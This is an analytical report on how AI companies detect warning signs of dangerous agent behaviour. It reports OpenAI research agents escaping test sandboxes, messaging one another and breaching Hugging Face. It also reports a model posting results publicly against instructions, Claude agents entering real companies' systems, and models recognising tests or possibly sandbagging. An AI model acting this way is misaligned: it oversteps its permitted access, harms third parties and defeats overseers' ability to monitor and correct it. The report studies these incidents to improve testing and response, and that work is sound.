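Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did, using AI-assisted monitoring, and made it public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) identifies the attacker as an autonomous agent system, but the company didn't yet know which model the system used or who was running it. To analyse the attack records, the company first tried commercial models, but they refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. It then used GLM-5.2, a model with published weights.

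OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its own data. A security alert on 19 July started OpenAI's investigation. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July.

The alert came 11 days after the agents reached the internet and eight days after the breach began. It was also partly luck, because agents triggered it in a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of the breach from Hugging Face, whose investigators had found traces of OpenAI's systems.

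### Nine weeks of signs inside OpenAI

According to the technical report, unauthorised behaviour began in the spring. The table shows the number of days between each sign and the start of the breach on 11 July.

| Date | Sign | Who noticed at the time | Days before the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training tried to reach the internet and failed | No detection reported | 64 |
| 12 May | An agent left a message asking other agents for a missing file | No detection reported | 60 |
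| 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team, at about that time | 46 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity | On-call security staff | 14 |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service | Incident responders | 6 |

The early cases came from ordinary training tasks, such as filling in a spreadsheet whose source files the agent couldn't open. The first attempt failed and others succeeded 18 days later, the order that people who expect precursors would predict. On 26 May agents also used Hugging Face accounts that weren't theirs, although OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this to the July breach.

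On 27 June, responders traced the alert to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. The alert may have seemed less serious because a test of hacking will produce activity that looks like hacking.

The discovery on 5 July was harder to dismiss. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the known weaknesses and reported one to the software's developer. It restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

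The people leading the July response did not know how significant the agents' messages to one another were. Another team had seen some of these precursor messages in late May, six weeks before the breach by the report's dates, but the information had not reached the people who could act on it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

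OpenAI later searched the records of a training run that contributed to the research model. Agents had probed their surroundings for forbidden shortcuts increasingly often during training, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply. These rates could have served as a partial score for the danger, but OpenAI calculated them only afterwards. It had also tuned the search to behaviour it already knew about, so someone looking in May would probably have seen a less clear trend.

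### Another escape, and a warning from METR

OpenAI had already dealt with an escape by the model that disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which was built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test in which staff told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its environment and then posted the results on a public website. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

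OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on its failures and added monitoring of whole runs instead of single actions. It restored limited access several weeks before it published this account on 20 July. The company therefore knew before the breach that a persistent model could respond to an obstacle by escaping. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) identifies this model as one of the attackers, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. The dates make the identification doubtful, since OpenAI began the relevant training of the main attacking model in May or June and the Erdős result was public by about 20 May.

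An outside warning came in May, when METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside leading AI companies could plausibly start small deployments without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. OpenAI took part in the assessment, along with Anthropic, Google and Meta. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months and planned its next assessment for late 2026.

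The July incident only partly matches what METR described, because people had started the runs but didn't know what the agents were doing. METR's report, published about two months earlier, was still a useful warning about the general danger, but OpenAI could not have used it to identify which test to stop.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

Anthropic had reported in April that a version of Claude Mythos Preview escaped a restricted environment. The Next Web (2026) reports that the model emailed a researcher to say it had escaped. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) adds that the researchers had instructed it to try to escape. The episode was therefore good evidence that the model could escape, but much weaker evidence that it would do so unasked.

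After OpenAI's statement in July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cyber test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had reached the internet. Fortune (2026) dates the earliest to April. In each case, Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but Irregular, the company running the environment, had left a connection open by mistake. While searching for its target, Claude broke into real systems. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 opened a database with several hundred rows of data from a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three affected companies had not noticed.

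A later search covered 481 million transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner. According to 0dev's *Anthropic Discloses Fourth Incident of Unsanctioned Claude Access to Live Systems*, the fourth happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. If that date is right, an agent being tested attacked real systems about six months before the Hugging Face breach.

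These cases differ from OpenAI's because Claude didn't have to break out of anything and had reason to think its targets were part of the exercise. The incidents show that evidence of a precursor can go unnoticed in a company's records for months. Anthropic found the April case about three months after it happened, and only because another company's accident prompted it to look. Anthropic has since agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

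### What OpenAI stopped

On 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July it shut down the service that supplied isolated computers for training, and later restored it with many more restrictions. By 23 July it had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down, but staff found and stopped one more version on 29 July.

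OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the breach and to early evidence that the coming Astra model might reach the company's highest level of concern for cyber abilities. Other research continued, and some paused work resumed under stricter controls, but OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

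The controls mostly changed which models OpenAI trained. In the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59% within a week of the company tightening the rules for Astra on 7 August. OpenAI says other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power.

For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the company now requires automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions in all training and tests that involve tools. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

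### Missed signs or too fast a step?

The final stage was fast. OpenAI's repairs kept the agents off the internet for just under two days. After regaining access, the agents took a little over three days to get into Hugging Face, and most of the breach happened over a weekend. They also used a previously unknown weakness, so OpenAI could not have repaired it in advance. A company that relied on weekly reviews, or on fixing each weakness after an agent had used it, would have acted too late.

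But stopping the runs would have prevented this breach, and OpenAI could do that quickly. It was able to start stopping them within hours on 19 July, so it could have done the same on 27 June, or kept them stopped after 5 July until it understood what the agents had been doing. The six days between the discovery on 5 July and the breach were enough time to pause the runs but not to rebuild the test environment, since some research was still waiting for security upgrades more than five weeks after the shutdown.

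The evidence therefore suggests that smaller signs preceded the escapes and that OpenAI failed to act on them adequately. It responded to the July sign by repairing the software and restarting the tests. After reading about the other escape, the blogger thezvi criticised this general approach, arguing that a company that keeps patching individual problems lets the underlying one grow.

The decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI hasn't said how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. Few such incidents have led to a serious attack on another company, so one escape is a weak predictor of a breach. Repeated escapes by related agents that then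 take control of an internal service are a much stronger predictor.

OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. If staff had to decide within 30 minutes of an alert, they would have had time to stop the runs. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI expanded the monitoring after it knew what had happened. But even before the breach, OpenAI had similar monitors on much of its other work and had not applied them to these tests.

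Hugging Face, the company that the agents attacked, could have read METR's report and the news about Mythos Preview, but it had no way to know that OpenAI's agents had been escaping from test environments since May. One team at OpenAI had 46 days of warning, OpenAI's incident responders had six, and Hugging Face had none.

### Ability and inclination

AISI's simulated attacks had already given warning that agents can attack a network, and OpenAI (2026) cited them in its July statement as evidence that such models could sustain long operations. The incidents in May were a warning that agents will attack without being asked, since nobody had told those agents to look for a way onto the internet. The danger was clearest to someone who had both pieces of evidence, but the evidence from May was private.

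Inclination is also harder to measure because it depends heavily on the situation. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and some of them may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorised messages. Agents were also more likely to join in when they had a larger budget for reasoning. The same model could have looked well behaved in a test with solvable tasks and short runs.

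The number of agents tested also affects whether a test would reveal an attack. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 3.5% of them joined the attack. At that rate, a test of ten separate agents would show no attack 70% of the time. A small test might miss the attack even more often than that, because agents in the incident took up goals from one another, and an agent tested alone has no other agents to take goals from.

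OpenAI found afterwards that the instructions and software of its public products can make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. This reduces the agents' inclination to attack but leaves their ability unchanged. Tests of inclination can therefore help a company decide whether to trust its own agents, but they give no warning of deliberate misuse. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

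## What can keep precursors out of sight?

OpenAI had records of its agents' early escapes but didn't act on them in time. In other cases the records contain no warning signs, because testers made too few attempts, stopped them too soon or set tasks that were too easy. Some of these problems only delay a sign, but others can prevent it from ever appearing.

### Too few attempts

An agent that succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt fails all $n$ attempts with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, after $n$ failures:

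$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 26%. If it fails all $n$ attempts and $n$ is large, the bound is close to $3/n$, so ruling out a success rate above 1% takes about 300 failures with no successes.

The cost of a run depends on the task. A 100-step run with Claude Opus 4.6 on *Odysseys*, a benchmark of long tasks on real websites, costs about $2.50 and takes about 30 minutes (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026). A full-length run with the same model on AISI's range The Last Ones cost about $85, and a typical successful run with GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy cost $429. In the table, failed runs are assumed to cost as much as these.

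| Failures in a row | Highest plausible success rate | Web task | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | $15 | $510 | $2,600 |
| 10 | 26% | $25 | $850 | $4,300 |
| 30 | 10% | $75 | $2,550 | $12,900 |
| 100 | 3% | $250 | $8,500 | $42,900 |
| 300 | 1% | $750 | $25,500 | $128,700 |

An AI company can easily afford the 300 runs in the last row for a single task. Time is a bigger problem. GPT-6 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy took a median of 42.6 hours, and 300 runs of that length would take almost a year and a half one after another. Running them all at once would take under two days but require 300 copies of the simulated network. Testing many tasks this thoroughly would be expensive. Doing 300 runs on each of METR's 228 tasks would take 68,400 runs instead of about a thousand, and at $85 each they would cost $5.8 million.

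Testers can save money by spreading their attempts over similar tasks, but they learn less than they would from the same number of independent attempts. Suppose an agent fails six times on each of 20 tasks. If its success rate is the same on every task, the 120 failures put an upper bound of 2.5% on that rate. If it always succeeds at some tasks of this kind and always fails at others, the five repeats of each task add no information, and it might still be able to do as many as 14% of such tasks.

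Testers who make too few attempts usually see the first success later. In the earlier example, successive models released two and a half months apart completed a task 1%, 6%, 17%, 34% and 51% of the time. With 300 attempts, testers would probably see a success from the first model. With six attempts per model, they would need to test four models to be as sure of seeing one, and would lose seven and a half of the ten months before the success rate passed 50%.

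Testers may see no precursor at all if one success is enough to cause harm, because attackers who make thousands of attempts may succeed first.

### Runs that stop too early

*Odysseys* has 200 tasks, many based on people's real browsing histories. In one, the agent must find ten knee surgeons in New York, check that their profile pages mention the right operations and list them in a spreadsheet. Each task has about six requirements on average. An AI judge checks each requirement separately, and a run is perfect if it meets them all.

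Opus 4.6 completed 44.5% of the tasks perfectly with a limit of 100 steps, and 76.5% when Jang and colleagues doubled the limit. The figure was still rising at the end, up from 67.0% at 180 steps, and 14.5% of the runs had used all 200. Under Ord's half-life model, going from 44.5% to 76.5% takes a threefold increase in time horizon, or nearly six months of progress at 3.6 months per doubling. A tester who kept the lower limit would have underestimated the model's abilities by about that much progress.

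The step limit mattered much less for a weaker model. On 76 of the hardest tasks, Qwen-3.5-9B completed one within 100 steps and no more by 200, while Opus 4.6's completion rate rose from about 10% to 65%. A low limit can therefore hide most of the difference between an old and a new model and make progress look slower than it is. AISI's token limits on The Last Ones likewise held back the newer models but not GPT-4o.

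When money is limited, a few long runs can be more informative than many short ones. Two 100-step attempts use as many steps as one 200-step attempt. If each 100-step attempt has a 10% chance of success and the two are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 19%, compared with 65% for the single 200-step attempt.

Testers can often tell from the records that a limit is too low. Opus 4.6 ran out of steps on 39% of the tasks under the lower limit, but still met 69% of the requirements on average. Its most common failure was gathering information until it had no steps left to write the requested document. After each set of runs, METR checks whether the model had enough tokens.

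Scoring can hide successes too. Jang and colleagues compared their scoring method with an older one, in which an AI judge gives a single verdict on the whole run. The older method missed 30% of the successes that human raters identified in 120 Opus 4.6 runs, while the new one missed 3%.

A step limit on a test delays the warning sign if later models learn to finish the task in fewer steps. But if the task takes at least 150 steps and the limit is 100, the test will show zero successes however capable models become.

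### Weak elicitation

Step limits are one part of elicitation. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score on a routine test and the score it could reach with extra training and the best tools, prompts and computing budget.

Nobody can measure the whole gap, because nobody knows the best possible setup. Evaluators can estimate part of it by improving the setup in stages and recording how much the score rises each time. If several different improvements add almost nothing, the remaining gap is probably small, at least for methods of that kind. Evaluators can also read failed runs to separate failures caused by a lack of ability from those caused by, say, a broken tool or a misread format requirement. METR fixes what it calls spurious failures on its practice tasks before starting the main test.

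Another method is to retest an old model with newer tools. Any improvement must come from the tools, so it shows how much the original test missed. It also shows what attackers may later get out of a model whose weights are public, since they can keep improving their tools after its release.

Pimpale and colleagues' two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified differed by 33 points because of differences in the effort put into the agent. Under the half-life model, that gap corresponds to a 4.4-fold longer time horizon, or nearly eight months of progress. This is a rough conversion of two forecasts, but it suggests that weak elicitation could use up most of the warning time that a trend provides.

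Outside evaluators depend partly on the developer to detect precursors. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied on its own tests and the model's written reasoning, but also on OpenAI's assertions about elicitation and expected abilities. METR concluded that further development over the next six months would pose low risk if trends held, but that it could not rule out a sharp break from them.

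Weak elicitation normally delays a warning sign until somebody builds a better setup. If an evaluator builds it first, there is still a warning, though a late one, but if a criminal does, there may be no sign before an attack.

### Tests that are too easy

To measure an agent's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the agent fails as well as tasks it completes. If the agent completes nearly all of them, there is little data on the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. The confidence interval then widens, whereas on an ordinary benchmark the best models' scores bunch together near the top.

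When METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, only five of the 228 tasks in the test were longer than 16 hours. The 95% confidence interval for the model's horizon ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, the ends of that interval are almost ten months of progress apart, so METR could not tell from the measurement whether Mythos Preview was behind the trend or far ahead of it.

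Individual tasks also strongly affect time-horizon estimates at the top of the range. METR at one point put Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours. Adding or removing a single task could have lowered that estimate to about eight hours or raised it to about 20, a difference of nearly five months on the recent trend (METR's Joel Becker, quoted in Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

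METR had expected this. It enlarged its suite in January 2026 and, in its February progress report, already described the new version as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could complete almost all of its tasks (METR, 2026).

Harder tasks are expensive because METR has to find out how long they take people. Lee calculates that, at METR's minimum pay of $50 an hour, one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Three attempts at each of ten such tasks would cost at least $240,000. Many programmers would also have to leave their jobs to take part.

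METR has often estimated how long tasks take people rather than measuring it. Only about one in six of the tasks over eight hours in its January suite had a time measured from people (METR, 2026). ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widens METR's reported confidence intervals for models' horizons by 14%.

The new suite that Kinniment and colleagues published in November partly fixes this by including tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite. According to Faisal, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks in the new suite that would take a person about a working week. In April, Lee had used a doubling time of six or seven months to project that models would reach this length in 2027.

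The extra room may not last. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would go from one-week tasks to four-week tasks in just over seven months, by the summer of 2027. METR would then need even longer tasks, and timing one person on one of them would take at least four weeks of full-time work.

According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed METR's move to more open-ended tasks, but that a fuller understanding would take much more work. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading any time horizon alongside plots that show whether the time a task takes humans tracks its difficulty for AI, particularly as benchmarks add longer tasks.

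A near-perfect score on an easy test suite is a sign that the model is capable, but the suite can miss all progress between its longest task and a dangerous one. If the longest task would take a person 30 hours and the dangerous project would take a month, evaluators won't see the gradual progress in between until somebody builds harder tests, which can take months.

### What outsiders cannot see

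A company can have good evidence of a precursor while the public has none. METR publishes a time horizon only once a model is public, even if it tested the model earlier. OpenAI did not plan to release the research model that took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so METR would never have published a time horizon for it.

Results for public models can be late too. METR added GPT-5.2 to its chart on 4 February 2026, about two months after OpenAI released it. GPT-5.2 was the best model on the chart for sixteen days, until METR added Opus 4.6, which had a time horizon about twice as long.

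Late publication delays the warning for outsiders. If a company never releases the model or the result, the public gets no warning, although the company can still act.

METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how much outsiders can miss even when an independent evaluator has access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. The staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. Anthropic supplied free tokens but did not pay METR.

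The main finding was that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The published evidence is mostly one measure, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Since October 2025, this index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure is lower, at 1.4, when every developer's models are included. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered for the difference. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

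METR could say whether its conclusions depended on the evidence that Anthropic had redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Access to the redacted evidence would not have settled everything either. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

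Outsiders therefore have to fill the gaps with assumptions. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tried to estimate how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers if overall progress has doubled. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted material.

The calculation starts from two sources of progress, larger training runs and better methods. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve more than twice as fast for total progress to double, so Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour grows, labour has to increase by the square of that range, or four to nine times. Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten times because ideas become harder to find as researchers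 use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

The answer depends heavily on assumptions that nobody outside Anthropic can check. If labour mattered twice as much as computing power, the middle step would give about three to five times instead of four to nine. If it mattered half as much, the step would give eight to 27 times. Anthropic's internal data might narrow this range.

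Public summaries can also sound more certain than the private evidence. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

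Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress, if AI is plausibly the cause, as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after that date. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. If the pace has doubled, a 16-week delay now covers as much progress as 32 weeks did before.

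Readers can at least see that something is missing when a report is redacted. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any redactions in its February report, but METR found that the report relied substantially on evidence that was not public. The evidence included internal tests of AI research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, all of which the report only summarised.

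### Models that recognise tests

Everything so far assumes that a model performs as well as it can in a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A model that detects a test could behave better than it would elsewhere, which would hide an inclination, or fail on purpose, which would hide an ability.

The evidence for the first concern is stronger. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage work and had access to an unredacted copy. According to PulseAugur, METR agreed that the risk was low but worried that the model's awareness of being tested could weaken the assessment of its behaviour, and that some bad behaviour might have gone undetected.

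The evidence that recent models hide dangerous abilities by failing on purpose is much weaker. The 2026 cyber tests suggest the opposite, since Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did better than the trend predicted. A model trying to look harmless would probably not have completed The Last Ones. But the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because a model that failed convincingly would look like one that lacked the ability.

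Deliberate underperformance can hide a warning sign more completely than the other causes can. More attempts would not help, since a model that fails deliberately could fail all 300 times. Longer runs and harder tasks would not help either. Further training on the task might, because training strengthens whatever behavior leads to success, but if the model never succeeded, there would be little to strengthen.

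Evaluators can also read a model's written reasoning for signs that it is holding back, but only if the model does that part of its thinking in writing. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measured how much Astra can do without written reasoning. Its rough estimate is a 50% horizon of 15 to 40 minutes, though Astra completed so much of the test suite that the researchers could only place the horizon between eight minutes and an hour. Their earlier median forecast, from data up to April 2026, was that models could pass seven minutes by 2028. If a model can do that much work without writing anything down, it may also be able to decide to fail a test without leaving a trace in its written reasoning.

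## How often would models have to be tested?

A test that detects a precursor is of little use if protection can't be ready in time. Evaluators might decide that agents become dangerous once they can complete tasks of a certain length, and set an alarm at a shorter length. The warning time is then how long agents take to get from the alarm level to the danger level. It has to cover the gap between tests, running the test, deciding how to respond and putting protection in place.

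### The timing condition

Let $L$ be the dangerous task length, $A$ the time horizon at which the alarm goes off, and $D$ the doubling time. Going from $A$ to $L$ takes $\log_2(L/A)$ doublings, so protection is ready in time if

$$D\,\log_2\frac{L}{A} > I + T + R$$

$I$ is the interval between tests, $T$ is the time one test takes, and $R$ is the time needed to decide and put protection in place. The whole interval counts because an agent may pass the alarm level the day after a test. The average delay before the next test would be only half the interval, but a safety plan has to allow for the longest delay.

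With the 3.6-month doubling time from Kinniment and colleagues, an alarm set at a quarter of the dangerous task length gives 7.2 months of warning, because agents need two more doublings to become dangerous. If tests are three months apart, each test takes two weeks and the response takes two months, protection is ready after 5.5 months, which is 1.7 months early. If the doubling time halves, the warning shrinks to 3.6 months and protection is 1.9 months late under the same plan.

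A further halving is plausible, since METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. The 3.6-month estimate may already include some of that acceleration, so the second case assumes that progress speeds up again.

Allowing two weeks for a test is also optimistic, since METR took about two months to add GPT-5.2 to its chart. With a two-month delay, the plan would have less than a week to spare even at the current pace.

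Where the alarm should be set also depends on how often agents must succeed to be dangerous. For a 20-hour attack like AISI's The Last Ones, if they must succeed half the time, the danger level is a 50% horizon of 20 hours and the alarm should be set at five hours. If a 1% success rate is enough, Ord's half-life model puts the danger level at a 50% horizon of three hours, and the alarm should be set at 45 minutes.

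Errors in measuring horizons could also delay the alarm. The systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered could delay it by about four months, more than twice the time to spare in the example.

### What earlier alarms, more tests and prepared responses buy

The table shows how early or late protection arrives when evaluators change one part of the plan.

| Plan | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 1.8 months |
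|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.7 months early | 1.9 months late |
| Alarm at an eighth of the dangerous length | 5.3 months early | 0.1 months late |
| Tests every month | 3.7 months early | 0.1 months early |
| Response in two weeks | 3.2 months early | 0.4 months late |
| All three changes | 8.8 months early | 3.4 months early |

Lowering the alarm threshold from a quarter to an eighth adds one doubling time of warning, which gets shorter as progress speeds up. Monthly testing adds two months and a prepared response adds six weeks at any pace. The earlier alarm helps most at the current pace, but monthly testing helps slightly more if progress is twice as fast.

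An earlier alarm goes off for agents that are further from being dangerous. If companies respond with expensive restrictions each time, they will be tempted to raise its threshold again. More frequent tests take staff time, and the staff can become careless. Preparing a response in advance has fewer drawbacks, but it works only for measures that don't depend on details of the new model.

OpenAI's handling of Astra shows that a developer can decide to pause some work on a model and do so within days, but may need weeks to build the protection. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a few days of internal tests, after which the company concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber ability. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without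 human help. OpenAI announced the result the next day and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra training runs and tests were still waiting for security upgrades.

The formula assumes that ability grows smoothly, but companies release models in steps. Suppose the best model's horizon is just under a quarter of the dangerous length, so the alarm doesn't go off. Its successor's horizon is 2.4 times as long, the gain Cotra reported from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. That is 60% of the dangerous length, so 2.7 months of warning remain instead of 7.2. Testing and responding take 2.5 months in the example, so evaluators would have to start within about five days. A gain of more than fourfold would leave no warning. Testing on fixed dates can't solve this problem, though evaluators can reduce it by testing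 each new model as soon as it exists.

### What should start a test

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that nine of 12 company policies addressed how often to test. Companies can base the timing of tests on the calendar, the computing power used in training, the model's measured ability, or its stage of development.

A fixed testing schedule is the easiest rule for outsiders to check, but the safe interval between tests depends on the pace of progress. With the alarm, test and response in the example, tests could be up to 4.7 months apart at the current doubling time, but only up to 1.1 months apart if the doubling time halved.

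Anthropic found that testing more often can also make the tests worse. Its first policy, from 2023, set a three-month interval. According to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026), the company finished one round three days late because staff were improving their elicitation. Some tests still lacked basic techniques, such as keeping the best of a model's several attempts. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Over six months, horizons would double at that year's doubling time of about six months, or grow 3.2-fold if they doubled every 3.6 months.

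Under a compute trigger, a developer tests a model after using a set amount of additional computing power. Google DeepMind adopted one in its first framework in 2024, aiming to test whenever effective compute had grown sixfold. Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were additional computing power. The company also aimed to test after every three months of fine-tuning.

Adjusting compute for better methods makes tests much more frequent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which raw compute and the efficiency of methods each grow threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. If each sixfold increase in effective compute triggered a test, tests would be about ten months apart. If the trigger were a sixfold increase in raw compute, they would be almost 20 months apart, long enough for horizons to grow more than 40-fold at the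 current doubling time. If better methods doubled the pace of progress, effective compute would grow 81-fold a year, but tests triggered by raw compute would still be almost 20 months apart.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* reports that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. Effective compute accounts for such gains in principle, but someone has to estimate how much the new methods helped, and the developer then has to predict how a given increase will affect a particular dangerous ability. Anthropic's early policy relied on a sixfold safety buffer based on such a prediction, and the company later acknowledged that its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence. Neither measure of training compute captures better scaffolds or larger budgets for running a finished model.

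If measured ability triggers the testing, the developer doesn't have to estimate a model's danger from its compute. The developer runs quick tests on every version of a model and starts a more thorough one when scores rise enough. OpenAI has built automated tests for such frequent testing and uses slower expert studies to check that they measure the right things. This kind of trigger can miss a danger, because a general benchmark score can rise slowly while a model acquires the one skill it lacked for a dangerous task.

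Developers can also require a test before anyone inside the company uses a new model. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a minimum testing period of ten days at first, possibly rising to 90. The developer would file a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights with an auditor and could use that version only for safety tests until the period ended. Training could continue, because stopping it would give developers a reason to save fewer versions for testing.

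The test time $T$ might have to grow because some problems appear only when agents work for a long time, remember earlier work or act in large groups. Longer tasks therefore increase both $T$ and the danger.

Testing before internal use is still too late for a model that causes harm during training. At OpenAI, agents in training reached the internet without permission about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Testing saved versions of a model during training can help developers respond earlier, but they also need to monitor the model between tests.

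Each of these triggers can catch risks that the others miss, so a developer needs several. Quick tests during training can show when a full test is urgent, and a full test before internal use can catch jumps in capability between models. A maximum time between tests is still useful after release, because new tools can make an existing model more capable.

### What the companies have committed to

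The main AI companies use different triggers and describe their safety margins in different ways.

| Current framework | What starts an assessment | Margin before the danger level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Every three to six months, with extra reports on some new models | Counts expected as well as observed acceleration |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | First external release, and later versions with meaningful new abilities | Alert thresholds, with no stated size |
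| OpenAI, April 2025 | Ability thresholds, supported by more frequent automated tests | A High level below the Critical level |

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the dangers of its models and the protections against them. Each report describes the situation as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For an unreleased model used internally, it publishes the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

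If Anthropic waited the longest reporting interval between tests, then with the example's test and response times it would need to set the alarm at about a fifth of the dangerous length, or about one twenty-sixth if the doubling time halved. The extra reports reduce this problem, but their 30-day limit starts when Anthropic reaches a judgement about a model, which may be long after the model exists.

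Anthropic's main threshold for automated research would also be a late alarm. The company counts it as met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. The baseline is the fastest pace Anthropic sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI. In the worked example, doubling the pace changed the result from nearly two months early to nearly two months late. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that earlier thresholds, with less demanding protections, might be sensible.

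Counting expected acceleration gives some margin, but only as far ahead as the company can forecast. People can also disagree about whether a company has met the threshold. In early November 2026, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it might be about to meet it. Cotra thought it already had, and Anthropic agreed a few days later.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to meeting the timing condition. Its alert thresholds are supposed to trigger an alert if a model might reach a dangerous level, called a Critical Capability Level, before the next full assessment. Evaluators may test more often or change the thresholds if faster progress makes the safety buffer too small. They also compare versions of a model after rounds of post-training, the training that follows initial training on large amounts of data.

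The framework gives neither the size of the buffer nor a maximum interval between tests, so outsiders can't calculate whether the buffer is large enough. It requires full assessments only before external release, although a model could speed up research inside Google before then. If a model sets off an alert but evaluators judge that it is still far from the dangerous level, they may move the threshold. This could correct a false alarm, but it could also use up the buffer.

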